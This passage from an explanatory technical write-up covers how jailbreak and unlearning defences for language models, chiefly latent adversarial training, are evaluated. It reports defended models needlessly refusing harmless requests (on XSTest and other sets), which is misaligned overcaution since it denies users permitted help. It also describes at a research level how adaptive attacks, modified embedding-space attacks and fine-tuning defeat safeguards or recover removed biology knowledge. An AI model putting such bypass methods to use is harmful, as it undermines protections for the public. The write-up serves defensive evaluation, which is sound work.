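| | LAT with KL benign term, reproduced | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| | LAT with supervised benign term, reproduced | 30.0% | 52.5% |

No single attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the requests to the released LAT model, but for 40% of the requests, at least one attack succeeded. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably used 40 requests. In that case, 40% is 16 requests, and the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 55%.

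The choice of attacks strongly affects such totals. When Li and colleagues combined six automated attacks on a LAT version of Llama-3, the total was only 10%. The two tests also used different requests and graders, so the difference in attacks may not explain the whole gap.

The reproduced Llama-3 model did much worse than the released one, although both used LAT with the KL term. A published score therefore applies only to the model that was tested, and a developer who trains another model with the same method has to test it again.

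### More than one grader

In their 2024 jailbreak study, Sheshadri and colleagues graded the same attacks on Llama-2 with both StrongReject and the HarmBench grader. Each cell below gives the StrongReject result first and the HarmBench result second.

| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.177 / 0.390 | 0.065 / 0.180 | 0.030 / 0.177 |
| Prefilling | 0.277 / 0.594 | 0.073 / 0.215 | 0.043 / 0.146 |
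| AutoPrompt | 0.082 / 0.229 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.007 / 0.021 |
| GCG | 0.168 / 0.417 | 0.007 / 0.028 | 0.019 / 0.080 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.208 / 0.949 | 0.026 / 0.111 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

The many-shot attack on the original model works either a fifth of the time or almost always, depending on the grader. One likely reason is that StrongReject gives vague answers a lower score, while a grader that only labels answers as harmful or harmless counts vague ones as full successes.

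The two graders agree on which defence does better against each attack, but not on how much better. Under StrongReject, PAIR succeeds more than twice as often against R2D2 as against embedding-space training, while under HarmBench it succeeds almost equally often against both. Developers can put some trust in a ranking that both graders support, but have reason to be wary of any claim that a defence halves the risk.

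Two automatic graders can also share the same errors, so people need to read some of the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four ordinary chat models under attack. A fine-tuned version of StrongReject had marked all of these replies as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper mistakenly attaches that percentage to the harmless replies). On a balanced sample of the labelled replies, four other graders were on average only slightly better than chance.

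That last result understates accuracy over a whole test, because the sample left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. Grading errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts, such as Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 per request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful, 10,000 harmless replies will produce about ten false successes.

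*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Suppose a grader reports 40% for an undefended model and 20% for a LAT model. If its precision is 75% on the first model's replies and 25% on the second's, the corrected rates are 30% and 5%, so the defence cut the success rate by a factor of six rather than two. If the precisions were reversed, the corrected rates would be 10% and 15%, so the defence would have made attacks more successful.

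Precision therefore has to be measured separately for each model. This is especially important for LAT, because Li's red teamers found that their LAT model often began a harmful answer and then broke off, leaving the grader a mixed reply to classify. The correction also accounts only for false alarms. To find harmful replies that the grader missed, someone has to read a sample of the replies it marked as safe.

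### Shortcuts in the test

Multiple-choice tests don't need a grader, but a model can get answers right without knowing the subject. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three large models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

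An unlearned model whose score rises from 25% to 45% after fine-tuning may have regained some biology knowledge, or it may only have regained a tendency to choose long answers. In the 2024 relearning test, the model trained with RMU and LAT rose from 25% to 43%, which is still below the score for the longest-answer rule. Answer length is a much less plausible explanation for the 64% that Che's RMU model with LAT reached after tampering.

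Because of these shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter tests on their filtered models. The multiple-choice test leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps 868. The cloze, or fill-in, test leaves out 197 questions that make sense only with the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and keeps 1,076.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the 868 questions left after 405 were removed, and 46.3% on the fill-in version. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop on the fill-in version, because that format also prevents a model from using real knowledge to compare the options. The model trained on strongly filtered data scored 49.1% on the 405 removed questions and 34.7% on the other 868, so its score on the full test would have overstated how much dangerous biology it knew.

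A low score can also be misleading if the model is unused to multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 such questions. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap of roughly ten points remained, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause the filtered model's low score.

### Whether the model still works

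A broken model can easily pass a safety test, and no single measure of ability detects every kind of damage. The next table shows this with scores from before and after training, all given as percentages of the maximum.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 64 → 52 | 78 → 13 |
| Llama-3-8B, TAR | 64 → 54 | 78 → 12 |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with supervised benign term | 56 → 23 | 61 → 54 |

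Che's gradient-difference model scored 27% on biology under prompt attacks, the lowest of the eight methods, and kept most of its MMLU score. It could barely write fluent text, but a developer who looked only at those two scores would choose it. Developers can avoid this mistake by using Che's unlearning score, which includes MT-Bench.

By contrast, the Zephyr model in *MixAT* still wrote reasonable replies, but its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, and it answered only 45% of a set of harmless requests. It looked much more robust than the version trained with the KL term, which kept its MMLU score and answered 95% of the harmless requests. At least some of its apparent robustness probably came from this damage.

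A defended model may needlessly refuse only the harder harmless requests, as happened on OR-Bench. The released LAT version of Llama-3 answered every request in the easy set but only 63.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the undefended model answered 98.0% of the XSTest questions.

### Using tampering to estimate unseen prompt attacks

Testing a broad set of prompt attacks gives only a lower limit on what prompts can achieve, because someone may later find a better one. Che and colleagues therefore suggest testing models against stronger attacks than those expected in use, much as engineers design structures for loads well above those they expect. If someone who can change a model's weights can't extract its knowledge, someone who can only write prompts probably can't either.

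One study of 65 unlearned models compared the best prompt attack on each model with the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised biology accuracy at least as much as the prompt attack did on 64 of the 65.

The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack whose details only the co-authors from the institute knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This is a better test of the idea because the other researchers could not have chosen their methods to suit the attack.

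Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks can work, and the estimate is sometimes much too high. For RMU with LAT, the best tampering attack raised biology accuracy to 64%, while the best prompt attack reached only 39%. Low accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore reassuring, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that a prompt could recover as much. A developer who keeps the weights private and tests only with fine-tuning could reject a usable defence.

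#### How many attacks a test needs

Che and colleagues also examined how much the attacks overlap. They measured how much each of 11 attacks increased each model's biology accuracy, then applied principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few combined scores. Three such scores explained 89% of the variation, with the models weighted by their unlearning scores.

A developer can learn more from a few dissimilar attacks than from many similar ones. The success rates of the prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so a sixth prompt attack would have added little. Adding tampering attacks improved predictions of the worst prompt attack's success rate, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average success rate across prompt attacks.

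#### Limits of the estimate

All 65 models came from one base model, and 64 of them came from eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 separate models would. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, where only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted success well. They were also mostly weak when Che and colleagues tried to predict results on a different set of biology questions written by the institute.

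The evidence on refusals is weaker. Fine-tuning beat the best single-turn prompt attack on eight of the nine models, but the success of the two attacks was not clearly correlated across models. The success of tampering attacks did correlate with that of Cascade, the multi-turn attack. Cascade was often stronger than the tampering attacks, so a developer can't treat fine-tuning as an upper limit on what a multi-turn attack might achieve.

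### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated once attackers know which defence they face. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence designed to resist hidden instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones.

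None of the 12 defences used LAT. The most similar was circuit breaking, which an attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated on every HarmBench request. In Li's 2024 study, six automated attacks had jailbroken a circuit-breaking model on only 8.3% of HarmBench requests. The two studies may have used different circuit-breaking models, but the contrast suggests that LAT may also be vulnerable to a trained attacker, since it did about as well as circuit breaking against those six attacks.

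Nasr and colleagues criticise defences that train on a fixed collection of attacks. They note that adversarial training has produced real robustness only when the adversary searches for new perturbations throughout training. LAT does this, which is one reason to expect more of it. But the robustness extends only to the kinds of attack the adversary searched over, so an adaptive attacker can look for prompts that push the activations outside the limits LAT sets on perturbations.

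Small changes to an attack can be enough to defeat a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler retested circuit breaking after making three modifications to the embedding-space attack from the original evaluation. The modified attack succeeded every time against both released models. The paper calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims about safety.

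An adaptive test of a LAT model would start with an attacker trained against that particular model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a practical way to do this. It trained a new attacker from scratch for each combination of model and defence, using 15 harmful requests, then measured the attacker's success on 85 others. Success on the 15 shows whether the attacker learned anything, and success on the 85 shows whether it found a weakness that extends to new requests. If the attacker fails even on the 15, the developer should check for a problem with the attack before crediting the defence. Hossain and colleagues took similar care with tampering by running their automated search for each model and fine-tuning attack, with a limit on how much ability the model could lose.

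Human attackers are still needed alongside automated ones. On a selection of defences and tasks, Nasr's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. For LAT, the nearest equivalent is the test by Li's red teamers, whose success rate was 75.4%.

Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try. Sheshadri and colleagues had done both in 2024. They released their models' weights, which let other groups find weaknesses that the original six attacks had missed.
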